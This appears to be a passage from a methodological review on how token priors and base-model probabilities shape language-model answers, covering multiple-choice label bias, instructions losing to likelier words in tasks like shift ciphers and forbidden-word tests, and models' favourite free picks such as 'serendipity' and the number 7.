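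Without reasoning, the model chose C most often and rarely chose D. With reasoning, it chose C almost every time and never chose D, although the right answers in MMLU are spread quite evenly across the letters. Accuracy fell from 38.0% to 35.6%. The letters' priors, measured with a neutral prompt, accounted for 68% of the variance in how often the model chose each letter without reasoning and 93% with it. The researchers compare this to confirmation bias, in which reasoning reinforces an early leaning.

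They then had the model reason about each option separately and used that reasoning only to score the same option, a method they call APriCoT ("agnostically primed chain of thought"). With this method, the model spread its choices almost as evenly as the right answers, accuracy rose to 42.8%, and the variance associated with the priors fell to 35%.

The correlation behind these percentages of variance was negative, meaning that letters with a higher probability in the neutral prompt were chosen less often on the exam. The model favoured C, although C had the lowest prior and A the highest. If it had been choosing letters because they were likely tokens, it should have favoured A. The researchers say they cannot explain this. When they measured the priors with counterfactual prompts instead, the priors accounted for 12% of the variance or less in all three conditions. These results are evidence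 of a strong bias between letters, but not that token frequency caused it.

These results also don't show that reasoning makes label bias worse in general, because they come from one small model with short reasoning and an unusual scoring method. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reason and then give a letter in the ordinary way, the spread in its accuracy fell from 5.5 to 4.5 points on MMLU and hardly changed on another exam.

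### Reading the wrong token

All these corrections assume the researcher has read the model's answer in the right place. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested whether the most likely letter at the start of a reply matches the answer the model then writes. They told four post-trained models to reply with a single letter, and trained a separate model to identify the choice in each written reply.

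The answer letter with the highest probability at the first token differed from the written answer in 10.2% of cases for Mistral-7B, 35.3% for Llama-2-13B, 51.4% for Llama-2-7B and 56.8% for Gemma-7B. One reason was that some models didn't begin their reply with the letter. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its letter probabilities at the first token were not the probabilities of its answer. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% when scored by the first token and 50.8% when scored by the written reply.

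The written answers also had less label and position bias. For Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B, they were less biased than the first-token answers, even when those were corrected with PriDe. For Mistral, which usually began with the letter as instructed, reading the text gave no such advantage, and PriDe reduced the bias further. Dividing by a prior can correct the balance between letters, but if the probabilities were read at the wrong point in the reply, they still don't give the model's answer. Wang and colleagues also tried reading the second token for Llama and the third for Gemma, which helped slightly.

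The space before the answer letter can also affect accuracy. Most models have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front of it. The natural next token is the plain letter if the prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, but it includes the space if the prompt ends at the colon. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared these two set-ups in 15 open models. Every model was more accurate on MMLU when the letter's token included the space, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of them.

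The gains on MMLU were at most about 2.5 percentage points, but they changed which model came first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led with the space in the prompt, and Qwen 2.5 72B led with the space in the token. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions, Qwen 2.5 72B gained over 11%. The study measured accuracy and confidence, not label bias, but its results are a reason to measure the prior and the answer with the same version of the token, since a correction based on plain "A" may be wrong for "A" with a space. Published studies differ in where they put the space. Santurkar and colleagues put it in the prompt in their opinion surveys, while Zheng and colleagues included it in the token.

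Researchers can add up the probabilities of all versions of a label, such as "A" and "a", instead of choosing one, but this may introduce a new bias. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, counted every token that matches the label when spaces and capitalisation are ignored. For A, that includes "a" preceded by a space, which is also the English article. The rule therefore counts any probability the model gives to the article as support for option A. Option B gets no similar boost, because "b" is not a common word. Their prompt ended with "I choose Option", where an article is an unlikely continuation, so the effect was probably small. It could be serious with an ending such as "I would choose", which an article could easily follow.

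### When a provider hides the probabilities

PriDe and contextual calibration both need the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter. Many companies that offer models through an API provide only some of these probabilities, or none. *Mind the Gap* left out proprietary models for this reason.

Researchers can instead estimate letter probabilities by repeated sampling. For GPT-3.5, Zheng and colleagues collected 100 answers to each prompt and used the share of each letter as its probability. This takes many queries, because PriDe needs several versions of each sampled question, and the estimates are imprecise for rare answers. A letter with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 answers. Its estimated probability would then be zero, which has no finite logarithm, so the researcher would need a rule for handling zeros before averaging the logarithms.

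Sampling error can also carry through to the corrected result. In the earlier example, A had a probability of 0.60, but a sample of 100 answers could by chance contain 70 A's, about two standard errors too many. With the same prior, the corrected share for A would then be 0.44 instead of 0.33. Averaging the model's choices over different option orders makes the distribution of answers more even, but it avoids taking logarithms and works with any model that returns text.

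### How large the bias is in recent models

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives no single figure for the size of the bias, partly because the size depends on how different the options are. Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of content by asking 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, labelled A and B, with the same expected return and risk. The models had to answer with one token, without reasoning first. An unbiased model should give each label a probability of one half.

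Their symmetry index is

index = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)]

The score is 1 for an even split, 0 when one label gets everything, and 0.1 for a split of 95% to 5%. Nine of the 12 models averaged below 0.1, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The clearest exceptions were two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B at 0.84 and Gemma 2 9B at 0.80. Newer and larger models therefore did not split their answers more evenly in this test.

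A always came first, so the index doesn't separate the effect of the label from that of position. Six of the seven open models tended to choose the first option. Buchanan and Foster report in a footnote that replacing A and B with randomly selected tokens did not meaningfully change their results. This suggests that position mattered more than the letter, though they give no figures. The index also doesn't show which label a model favoured, or whether it favoured the same one for every pair of portfolios.

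Models with such a lopsided result could still do well on an exam. A 95-to-5 split is a bias of about 3 in log-odds. If content favours the other option by 3, the two cancel and the model is equally likely to pick either. If content favours it by 6, the model picks it 95% of the time. Once Buchanan and Foster had averaged over both orders, every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. The bias matters most when the options are close in value, which is common in questions about preferences and less common in exams with one clearly right answer.

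Studies of exam-style tasks report smaller effects. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) had models choose the moral of a fable from five options. The choice of labels had little effect on the results overall, but some open models showed label bias. In *Mind the Gap*, replacing letters with numbers changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU by less than two points. Overall accuracy can hide a bias, though, because a model that favours A gains on questions where A is right and loses on the rest.

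### Where models put the right answer in questions they write

Teachers and researchers also use models to write multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) examines where models place the right answer when nothing in the task favours one position. Ten language models wrote questions about school subjects and news articles, and five models that can process images wrote questions about pictures.

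When writing multiple-choice questions, the Llama models tended to put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all of them used D too little. For questions about school subjects, an even distribution would have required moving about a third of Gemini 3 Pro's right answers, compared with about an eighth of Mistral-7B's. An uneven answer key can distort later tests because a model that outputs B when unsure will do better on an exam whose author also favoured B.

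The researchers then asked for the options without letters. The right answer moved toward first place, the opposite of what would be expected if the letters caused the imbalance. But in most of the models Zheng and colleagues tested, removing the letters had reduced bias in answering questions. Findings about how a model answers questions may therefore not apply to how it writes them.

Tang and colleagues also found that the right answer's position is partly predictable before the model has written any of the options. A small classifier, trained on the model's internal activity while it wrote the question, predicted the position better than chance. The model may be planning the position, or certain kinds of question may tend to go with certain positions. To test whether this activity influences the position, the team altered it in Llama-3.2-3B in a direction associated with B. Up to 22% of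 right answers that had been at A moved to B, compared with 8% to 10% for changes in random directions. Some of the altered runs also produced a different question, so the change did not affect position alone.

If the position is partly settled this early, the probability of the letter token at the end of the question does not fully explain it. Asking for a balanced answer key helped, especially with larger models and those trained to reason, but smaller models still struggled. Shuffling the options after the questions are written balances the answer key whichever positions the model favours.

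## Instructions that lose to a more likely word or letter

When a researcher tells a model exactly what to write, any other output is a failure, but the model may have failed only because another word was much more likely. If someone reads the failure as the model's own choice, it is an apparent override. One way to check is to compare what the model writes when it fails with what it writes without the instruction.

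### A constructed test with opening letters

In each of 300 trials of a hypothetical test, a researcher asks a model an everyday question and tells it to begin its reply with a letter that rarely opens a sentence, such as K or V. The model begins with a different letter in 60 trials. Several of these replies begin with T, and the researcher wonders whether the model prefers T strongly enough to override the instruction.

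The researcher therefore asks the same questions without the instruction. Suppose 20% of these replies begin with T, because many English sentences open with "The", "This" or "There". If the model wrote its usual kind of reply in the 60 failed trials, about 12 of those replies should begin with T. Chance would typically move that number by about 3 in either direction, so a count of 12 or even 16 needs no further explanation, but a count of 40 would.

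This reasoning rests on a mixture model. With probability 1 − q the model obeys, and with probability q it draws the opening letter from its ordinary distribution. If b is the share of ordinary replies that begin with the requested letter, then

observed obedience = (1 − q) + q · b

The last term is there because an ordinary reply sometimes begins with the requested letter by luck. Solving for 1 − q removes the luck:

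corrected obedience = (observed − b) / (1 − b)

Suppose the researcher next asks for replies that begin with T, and the model complies 84% of the time. The corrected figure is (0.84 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 80%. In the first 300 trials, the model began with the requested letter 240 times, also 80%, and the correction barely changes that figure because K and V are rare opening letters. After correction, the instruction therefore worked no better for T than for K and V.

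Finding 12 T's among the failures would be evidence against a special preference for T, but it would not explain why the model failed 60 times. The model would produce the same 12 T's whether it chose to ignore the instruction and answer normally or lost track of it.

The mixture model might also be wrong. The instruction might instead multiply the odds of the requested letter by the same factor in every trial. The other letters would keep their relative shares, so about 20% of the failures would begin with T under either model. The two models differ in their predictions for rare letters. A factor of 21 raises a letter from 20% to 84%, but it raises a letter from 1% to only 17.5%, whereas the mixture model predicts about 80%. A researcher should therefore request letters with a range of base rates, and use the correction only if obedience stays high for the rare ones.

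Getting 40 T's would not prove a choice either. A prompt that talks about letters may lead to more replies that open with "The letter K" or "To begin with K", which would raise the share of T's without any decision to favour T. Reading the failed replies would reveal this, as would a control prompt that mentions the letter without asking for it.

### Memo Trap and Resisting Correction

Published tests of this kind mostly use words instead of opening letters. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Two of the 11 winning tasks require text that differs slightly from what a reader would expect.

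In Memo Trap, the model has to give a well-known phrase a new ending. One of the 936 items is an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The researchers compared the probabilities of "heavy" and "fonder", and counted the model as correct if "heavy" had the higher one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

"Heavy" is a far more common English word than "fonder", so word frequency alone would favour the right answer. The words just before the answer make "fonder" more likely. The relevant meaning of "base distribution", of the three set out at the start of the report, is what a base model would predict in this context.

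Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly. One sentence contains the misspelling "prios", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "prios" and "priors" at that point in the copy. Small models usually copied such sentences correctly, but larger ones failed more often. On Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily with size in most model families, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

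These trends do not necessarily mean that larger models are more inclined to disobey. A small model that has not memorised the quotation is unlikely to favour "fonder", and it may favour "heavy" simply because the word has just appeared in the prompt. It would then answer correctly without following the instruction. Measuring the probabilities of the two endings with the instruction removed would show how strongly each model favours "fonder" by default.

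McKenzie and colleagues found that accuracy on Resisting Correction fell more sharply with size in two families of models that had been further trained on human ratings. This surprised them because such training is supposed to improve instruction-following. One possible reason is that raters like replies without spelling mistakes. If so, the correction of "prios" would partly reflect a trained habit of fixing spelling, and the score cannot separate that habit from the model's ordinary tendency to produce common spellings.

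McKenzie and colleagues also note that a model might give the famous word in Memo Trap as the start of a new ending. They suggest adding a full stop to each option to rule this out, and the "heavy" item as printed already has one.

The downward trend reversed on some tasks in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. On six tasks, including Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, accuracy fell with model size and then rose again. Accuracy fell throughout on four others and rose throughout on one. Wei and colleagues speculate that medium-sized models have learned an easier competing task, such as completing the famous quotation, and that only larger models can ignore it.

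A U-shaped curve can still end at a poor score. The largest PaLM model scored close to or below the smallest on Resisting Correction. On Memo Trap, it did not do substantially better than the smallest even after Wei and colleagues added a solved example to the prompt. Reasoning step by step before answering consistently helped models with at least 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 later scored below chance without such reasoning, which also suggests that size alone had not solved the problem.

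### Shift ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

In Memo Trap the instruction competes with one memorised phrase. Ciphers allow a more controlled test, because a researcher can vary how likely the right answer is while keeping the task the same. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Each coded message has exactly one right answer, and it should not matter whether that answer is sensible English.

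McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers much less accurately when the correct answer was an unlikely sentence. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unexpected ones to make a less likely set, and shuffled the words of that set to make a very unlikely one. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. Its errors tended toward familiar words. The correct decoding of one message was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", but GPT-4 turned "Annathon" into "Annabeth" and "Copyright" into "Prophetic".

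McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which says that

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as text. If the model decoded perfectly, every wrong answer would have a fit of zero and the second factor would make no difference. When the model is unsure of the letters, several candidates have a fit above zero. Suppose the right answer is the nonsense word STAZ, which fits the message 20 times as well as STAY, but STAY is 1,000 times as likely as text. The product is then 50 times as large for STAY as for STAZ.

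The researchers claim only that models' behaviour resembles the result of this calculation, not that models carry it out. They also say that unlikely answers are harder for models to produce than likely ones, but do not claim that models cannot produce them.

Shuffled sentences might be harder for models to handle whether they are input or output. To check this, McCoy and colleagues also had the models encode sentences, so that the unlikely text was the input. GPT-4's accuracy was 21% for likely inputs and 11% for unlikely ones, a much smaller gap than in decoding, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. Low accuracy on the likely inputs left less room for a drop, but the result supports the view that unlikely text causes the most trouble when the model has to write it. The problem also appeared outside ciphers. When GPT-4 reversed a list of words, it was right 97% of the time when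 the correct output was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one.

### Right letters, wrong word

A model that gets a cipher wrong may have decoded the wrong letters, or decoded the right ones and then written something else. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, separated the two by telling models to write each decoded letter before the whole word. The answers were seven-letter strings that ranged from ordinary words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the answer was, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

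The table gives GPT-4's results for a shift of 4, with 100 strings of each kind.

| Right answer | Letters right, word right | Letters right, word wrong | Letters wrong, word right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely string | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Unlikely string | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |

With unlikely strings, GPT-4 listed the right letters 21 times but then wrote the wrong word in 14 of those cases. With likely strings, it listed wrong letters 74 times but still wrote the right word in 34 of those cases. A bias toward familiar words explains both results, whereas a decision to defy the instruction would explain only the first.

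GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the underlying arithmetic. Its preference for real words may have been a reasonable guess about the task, since the worked example in the prompt decoded to "stay". Telling the model that the answer might be nonsense, or using a worked example that decodes to nonsense, would test this.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a later study of conflicting instructions, uses the term "response realization failure" for a similar slip, in which a model's written reasoning identifies the relevant instructions and correctly works out which of them apply, but the final response breaks them anyway. The study distinguishes this from cases where the reasoning misses an instruction or gives priority to the wrong one. Written reasoning in which the model considers an instruction and sets it aside is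 better evidence of a choice than a correct plan followed by a wrong word, but it is not conclusive, because the reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

Training a model to reason at length raises accuracy but does not remove the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but its gap between the two was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

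The model also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, in all four tasks that varied the answer's likelihood. OpenAI hid the reasoning, so the researchers could count these tokens but not read them. McCoy and colleagues suggest that likelihood could influence the model as it writes each step, or when it settles on one line of reasoning because the answer looks more plausible.

### Where the prior appears inside Llama 3

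Researchers can look inside an open model for the pull toward a more likely word. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) did this with the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*. In one example, the model decodes "jogjefm" with a shift of 1. It correctly lists the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then writes "infield" instead of "infidel". The error occurs at the first token of the answer, where the model writes "in" instead of "inf".

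The researchers looked for the prior in four steps:

1. They collected English words of seven letters that the model reads as two tokens.
2. They asked the model to guess the answer to a cipher question before seeing the coded text, and recorded its scores for the first tokens of all these words. This is a neutral prompt, and the scores are the model's prior.
3. They gave the model the actual questions and read its internal state at each of its 32 layers with a method called the logit lens. It converts a layer's internal state into scores for every token, as if the model had stopped computing there.
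4. For each question and layer, they checked whether the tokens that ranked high in the prior also ranked high in the layer's scores.

Most layers correlated significantly and positively with the prior on either nearly every question or almost none. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents the prior at only some stages of its computation, so it might be possible to separate the prior from the answer. But a correlation does not show that a layer causes the error, and with so many tokens in each comparison, even a weak correlation could be significant.

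They then tried to reduce the prior's influence on the cipher and two other tasks: counting a row of identical letters, where the model favoured multiples of ten, and forming a word from the first letters of other words. One method was to add "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. Another was to train the model on a few thousand examples of a task, changing either the whole model or a single layer. No answer token in the test set appeared in the training set, so the model could not succeed by memorising answers.

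| Method | Counting | Shift cipher | First letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Added sentence | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Training the whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Training the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added sentence gives the model no information about how to count or decode, so the large gains in two tasks are good evidence that the model could already do better than its usual answers showed. Part of the gain might come from greater care in general rather than less reliance on the prior. The sentence made little difference on the cipher.

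Training had much larger effects, but they are harder to interpret because thousands of examples might teach the model the task instead of uncovering an ability it already had. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on two tasks in which every right answer is rare text, multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters, and the gains were much smaller. After training on counting, the model no longer did best at multiples of ten and made more errors as the rows got longer, as one would expect if counting itself had become the main difficulty. The researchers acknowledge that training may have added some ability as well as reducing the prior's influence.

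Other methods failed. A small classifier trained to read the right answer from the model's internal state did well when the test answers had also appeared in its training data, but its accuracy fell to 0% when they were new. The researchers also removed the direction in the model's internal state associated with token frequency in web text. Accuracy was then 19.8% on counting and 6.7% on first letters, and they report no significant improvement overall. This second result is weak evidence that the errors do not come from word frequency alone, since removing the direction might have failed for other reasons.

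### Prior-aware decoding and the skipped letter

*Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding* (Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak, 2024) presents a correction that needs no training. It works on prompts that a researcher can split into an instruction and the text that follows it. In one of the paper's tasks, the prompt tells the model to write the alphabet without the letter D, then starts the answer with "A B C". The model should continue with E, but "A B C" makes D very likely.

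They first give a test for whether such a pull is strong. Let p(· | T, D) be the next-token distribution with both the task description T and the text D, and p(· | D) the distribution with the text alone. The text creates a strong prior if the two are nearly the same:

½ Σ |p(token | T, D) − p(token | D)| ≤ ε

The left side is the total variation distance, the share of probability that the instruction moves from some tokens to others. It is 0 if the instruction has no effect. The threshold ε is a small number that the researcher chooses.

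For GPT-2 XL, a base model from 2019 with about 1.5 billion parameters, the distance averaged 0.03 on the alphabet task, which means that adding the instruction moved only about 3% of the probability. The model gave the right letter a probability of 0.4%. The instruction had so little effect on GPT-2 XL's predictions that it makes little sense to say the model overrode it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a later model trained to follow instructions, the distance was 0.52.

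The correction, called prior-aware decoding, exaggerates whatever effect the instruction does have. The researchers run the model once with the full prompt and once without the instruction, and then combine the token scores:

corrected score = full + α · (full − without instruction)

This takes the factor by which the instruction changed each token's probability, raises it to the power α, multiplies the token's probability by the result, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Contextual calibration also divides by a prior, but here the researcher can choose how strongly to correct.

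Suppose a model gives D 90% and E 9% with the instruction, and D 98% and E 0.5% without it. D is still the favourite, but the instruction has made E 18 times as likely. If we ignore all other letters, E's corrected probability is 66% at α = 1 and 97% at α = 2.

Douglas and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that the model's distribution is a weighted product of two others:

p(model) ∝ p(whole prompt)^γ × p(local pattern)^(1 − γ)

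Here γ is the weight on the continuation that fits the whole prompt. If this account is right, setting α to (1 − γ)/γ recovers that continuation exactly. For example, if γ = 1/3, then α = 2. In this account the local pattern affects every draw, whereas in the mixture model of the opening-letter test the ordinary distribution determines only some of the draws.

These are the average probabilities of a correct continuation on the alphabet task, at temperature 1:

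| Model | No correction | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.4% | 2.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.7% | 7.5% | 27.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.5% | 6.4% | 22.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.4% | 8.5% | 26.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 52.6% | 61.3% | 64.9% |

Exaggerating GPT-2 XL's response to the instruction helped, so the instruction must have shifted the model's output in the right direction, even though the model almost never skipped the letter. It still failed most of the time after the correction. With α = 2, the method improved results in 41 of the 44 combinations of 11 models and four kinds of task. In two of the three exceptions, the instruction already had an unusually large effect on the model's distribution, so there may have been no strong prior to correct.

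Too large an α also magnifies random errors in the scores, and the right value is unknown in advance. The method can overrate rare tokens, like the scoring rule that favoured "propolis" over "honey" in the discussion of exams. Douglas and colleagues could use only the five most likely tokens for the OpenAI models, because the provider returned no others.

### Forbidden words and newer models

Commercial models still had simple versions of the problem in 2024. Douglas and colleagues report that GPT-4o, when told to write the numbers up to 30 except multiples of 13, left out 13 but included 26. Most work from 2025 and 2026 covers other instructions, such as a ban on certain words.

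*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) makes the same base-rate comparison as the opening-letter test. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the probability that the model's answer would begin with a particular word when nothing forbade it. They counted only the complete word ("Paris" but not "Parisian"). Then they forbade the word and collected 16 answers. The model broke the ban more often on prompts where the word had been more likely before the ban.

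The mixture model predicts this pattern even if the language model is equally likely to follow the ban on every prompt. If it ignores the ban 20% of the time, a word with an ordinary probability of 90% will appear in 18% of answers, and one with an ordinary probability of 10% will appear in 2%. A researcher who saw only the violations might conclude that the model follows the ban less reliably for the first word. If a word appeared more often with the ban than without it, that would need a different explanation, perhaps that mentioning the word had made it more likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* therefore measures the word's probability both with and without the ban, and takes the difference as the amount of suppression.

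Recent open models follow such bans fairly well. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models played a version of the game Taboo in which they had to describe a target word without using it or any of a list of related words. The researchers also collected descriptions without telling the models which words were forbidden. With its reasoning switched off, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b avoided all the forbidden words by chance in 24.7% of these descriptions. When the prompt listed the words, the model avoided them 82.5% of the time. The correction for luck reduces this to (0.825 − 0.247)/(1 − 0.247), or about 77%.

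With reasoning, the same model succeeded 92.3% of the time. The rates without a ban ranged from 24.7% to 34.0% across models, so the corrected figure should be between 88% and 90%. Without reasoning, a much larger share of the descriptions contained the target word. A word is often likely to appear in its own description, so these failures could be more cases of the model writing likely text instead of following an instruction, but the success rates alone are not enough to establish this.

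Reasoning doesn't always help a model follow an unusual instruction. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) altered well-known puzzles and mathematics problems so that the familiar solution no longer worked. Reasoning models often overrode clearly stated conditions and went back to the familiar solution. Sometimes they treated the input as unreliable, and sometimes they used only part of it. The probability of one word or letter cannot explain these errors, because the models return to a whole line of argument. A model whose reasoning calls a condition a mistake and replaces it also comes closer to making a choice than one that spells out "infidel" and writes "infield".

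The effect therefore outlasted the move to reasoning models, but its size in the leading models of 2026 is uncertain. The shift-cipher results for a reasoning model come from o1-preview in 2024, and gpt-oss-20b is much smaller than the leading commercial systems. If a current model decodes nearly all of the original messages correctly, repeating the cipher test would require harder ones. McCoy and colleagues had this problem with o1-preview when they compared common and rare versions of a task. The model sorted words almost equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but it did substantially better at alphabetical order, the common version, when every word in the list began with "i".

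## Free picks of words, numbers and names

A request such as "Pick a word" has no right answer, so a word that a model keeps giving can easily be mistaken for a preference. In a cipher task, by contrast, the researcher knows the right answer and can see when a likelier word has replaced it. Most free picks also have no lettered options, so the researcher can't swap labels to check whether the answer follows the content. Researchers have instead compared the picks with word frequencies in ordinary text and with the output of base models.

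### The One-Word Census

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", generally eight times each. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees and hammer for 95% of the tools. When the request was just "Pick a word", 372 of 816 replies (46%) were "serendipity" and 44 were "apple", the next most common answer.

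The one-word limit doesn't explain most of this. When Parikh dropped it and took the first answer in each longer reply, oak still led with 95%. Names were an exception. With the limit, 59% of the replies for a painter were "Picasso", but without it Vincent van Gogh came first. A one-word test puts artists whose usual names are two or three words long at a disadvantage, so some of the lead for "Picasso" came from the format.

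Parikh also scored how unusual each model's picks were. The score for an answer is

surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' replies that give the same answer)

with a small adjustment so that an answer no other model gave still gets a finite score. An answer that makes up half of the other models' replies scores 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores 2 bits. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

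A high score can come from wide sampling or from a steady but unusual favourite. Phi-4's score fell by about 2 bits when Parikh requested a temperature of 0, so much of its originality came from the sampler drawing less likely words. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, answered "gouda" all eight times when asked for a cheese. A preference for gouda and a high token prior for the word after that request would both produce these eight replies.

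People also have favourites, but weaker ones. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with surveys in which American students listed as many examples as they could. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies on average and 36% of the students' first answers. Oak was the first tree for 31% of the students. Some popular human answers were rare in the models' replies. For example, 14% of students began their list of fruits with "orange", but only 3 of 828 model replies were "orange". The comparison is rough because the students wrote lists and the models gave single words.

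### Is it just word frequency?

If models just output common words, the most frequent answer in each category should be the one that is most common in English. Parikh found this in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but of 828 vegetable replies, 92% were "carrot" and only 4 replies were "potato". When told to pick a word, models gave 122 different words, and "serendipity" was the 113th most common of them in English.

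Within categories, more common words tended to be picked more often, with an average correlation of 0.30. But a model that picked from the same answers in proportion to word frequency would give the most popular answer only 12% of the time on average, compared with the 63% that Parikh observed.

This is good evidence against word frequency as the main explanation, but weak evidence about a base model's probabilities. "Oak" is not an especially common word, but it may well be the most likely one after "Name a tree". A researcher has to test the base model to find out whether a favourite was already likely in that context before post-training.

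### Random numbers from base and post-trained models

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared how base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 pick random numbers. They tested the base model at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and four post-trained versions of each. They asked each version for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid replies. An even spread would give each of the 11 numbers about 9% of the replies.

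The base models came fairly close to an even spread of numbers. The post-trained versions gave far too many 7s, and Meta's own post-trained version gave 7 most of the time. On a standard measure of distance from an even spread, the post-trained versions were roughly ten or more times further away than the base models. But 7 was already the base models' most common number, so post-training amplified an existing skew.

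Post-training can turn a small initial lean into a large one, even if nothing in the training rewards the number 7 itself. Suppose a base model gives 7 a probability of 15% and each of the other ten numbers 8.5%. If post-training raises every probability to the power 5.5 and rescales, 7 ends up with about 69%. A reward for typical text, as discussed earlier, would sharpen the distribution like this. West and Potts report that the problem persisted when they used temperature to account for differences in entropy, so uniform sharpening may not fully explain it.

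The bias towards 7 also depended on what the model had already written. When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one reply, every version spread its numbers more evenly. The post-trained versions did this partly by avoiding repeats. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeated number, while sequences from the base models and from a real random number generator most often contained three repeats. The post-trained models gave 7 a high probability as a first pick, but that probability dropped once they had used it, whereas a fixed bias towards the token "7" would have produced a string of 7s.

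### What the base model can and can't rule out

Comparing a model with its base model controls for one of the three meanings of "base distribution", the base model's own probabilities in the context of the test. If the base model favours the same answer about as strongly, post-training need not have contributed anything. If the base model favours it less strongly, as with 7, post-training has amplified the preference. If the base model hardly ever gives that answer, the preference arose in post-training and should not be attributed to the base distribution.

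"Serendipity" is an example of the last case in at least one model. The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. Parikh asked each copy of OLMo 3.1 32B about 200 times to pick a word. The base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid replies. After supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, with 27 of 198 (14%). Its share then fell to 7% after direct preference optimization and to 2% after reinforcement learning. The base model may still give the word occasionally, but a rate much above 1.5% would probably have shown up in 199 replies. Two smaller series of open models never gave the word in 50 tries at any stage.

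For the census favourites in general, post-training mostly strengthened answers that the base model had already favoured. Parikh took the leading answers in each category, about six on average, and compared the probabilities that the base models gave them. The base models already ranked the census winner first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning left that figure at 68%, but the winners' average share of the probability among these candidates rose from 44% to 58%. The share of the model's replies that matched the census winner rose much more, from 23% to 54%, and later training stages changed that share little.

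The gap between 44% and 23% shows a problem with using base models as a control. A base model continues text and may not treat "Name a tree" as a request, so part of the jump from 23% to 54% came from learning to answer. Comparing the probabilities of fixed candidates avoids this problem but leaves out every answer not on the list. The base model's prompt is also plain question-and-answer text, while the post-trained model's is a chat, so the two contexts are never quite the same.

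Outside researchers can't test the base versions of most leading commercial models, but comparing two post-trained models that share a base is a partial substitute. Parikh compared DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2, which descend from the same base according to the developer's documentation. The two models' most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Their shared base distribution can't by itself explain these differences.

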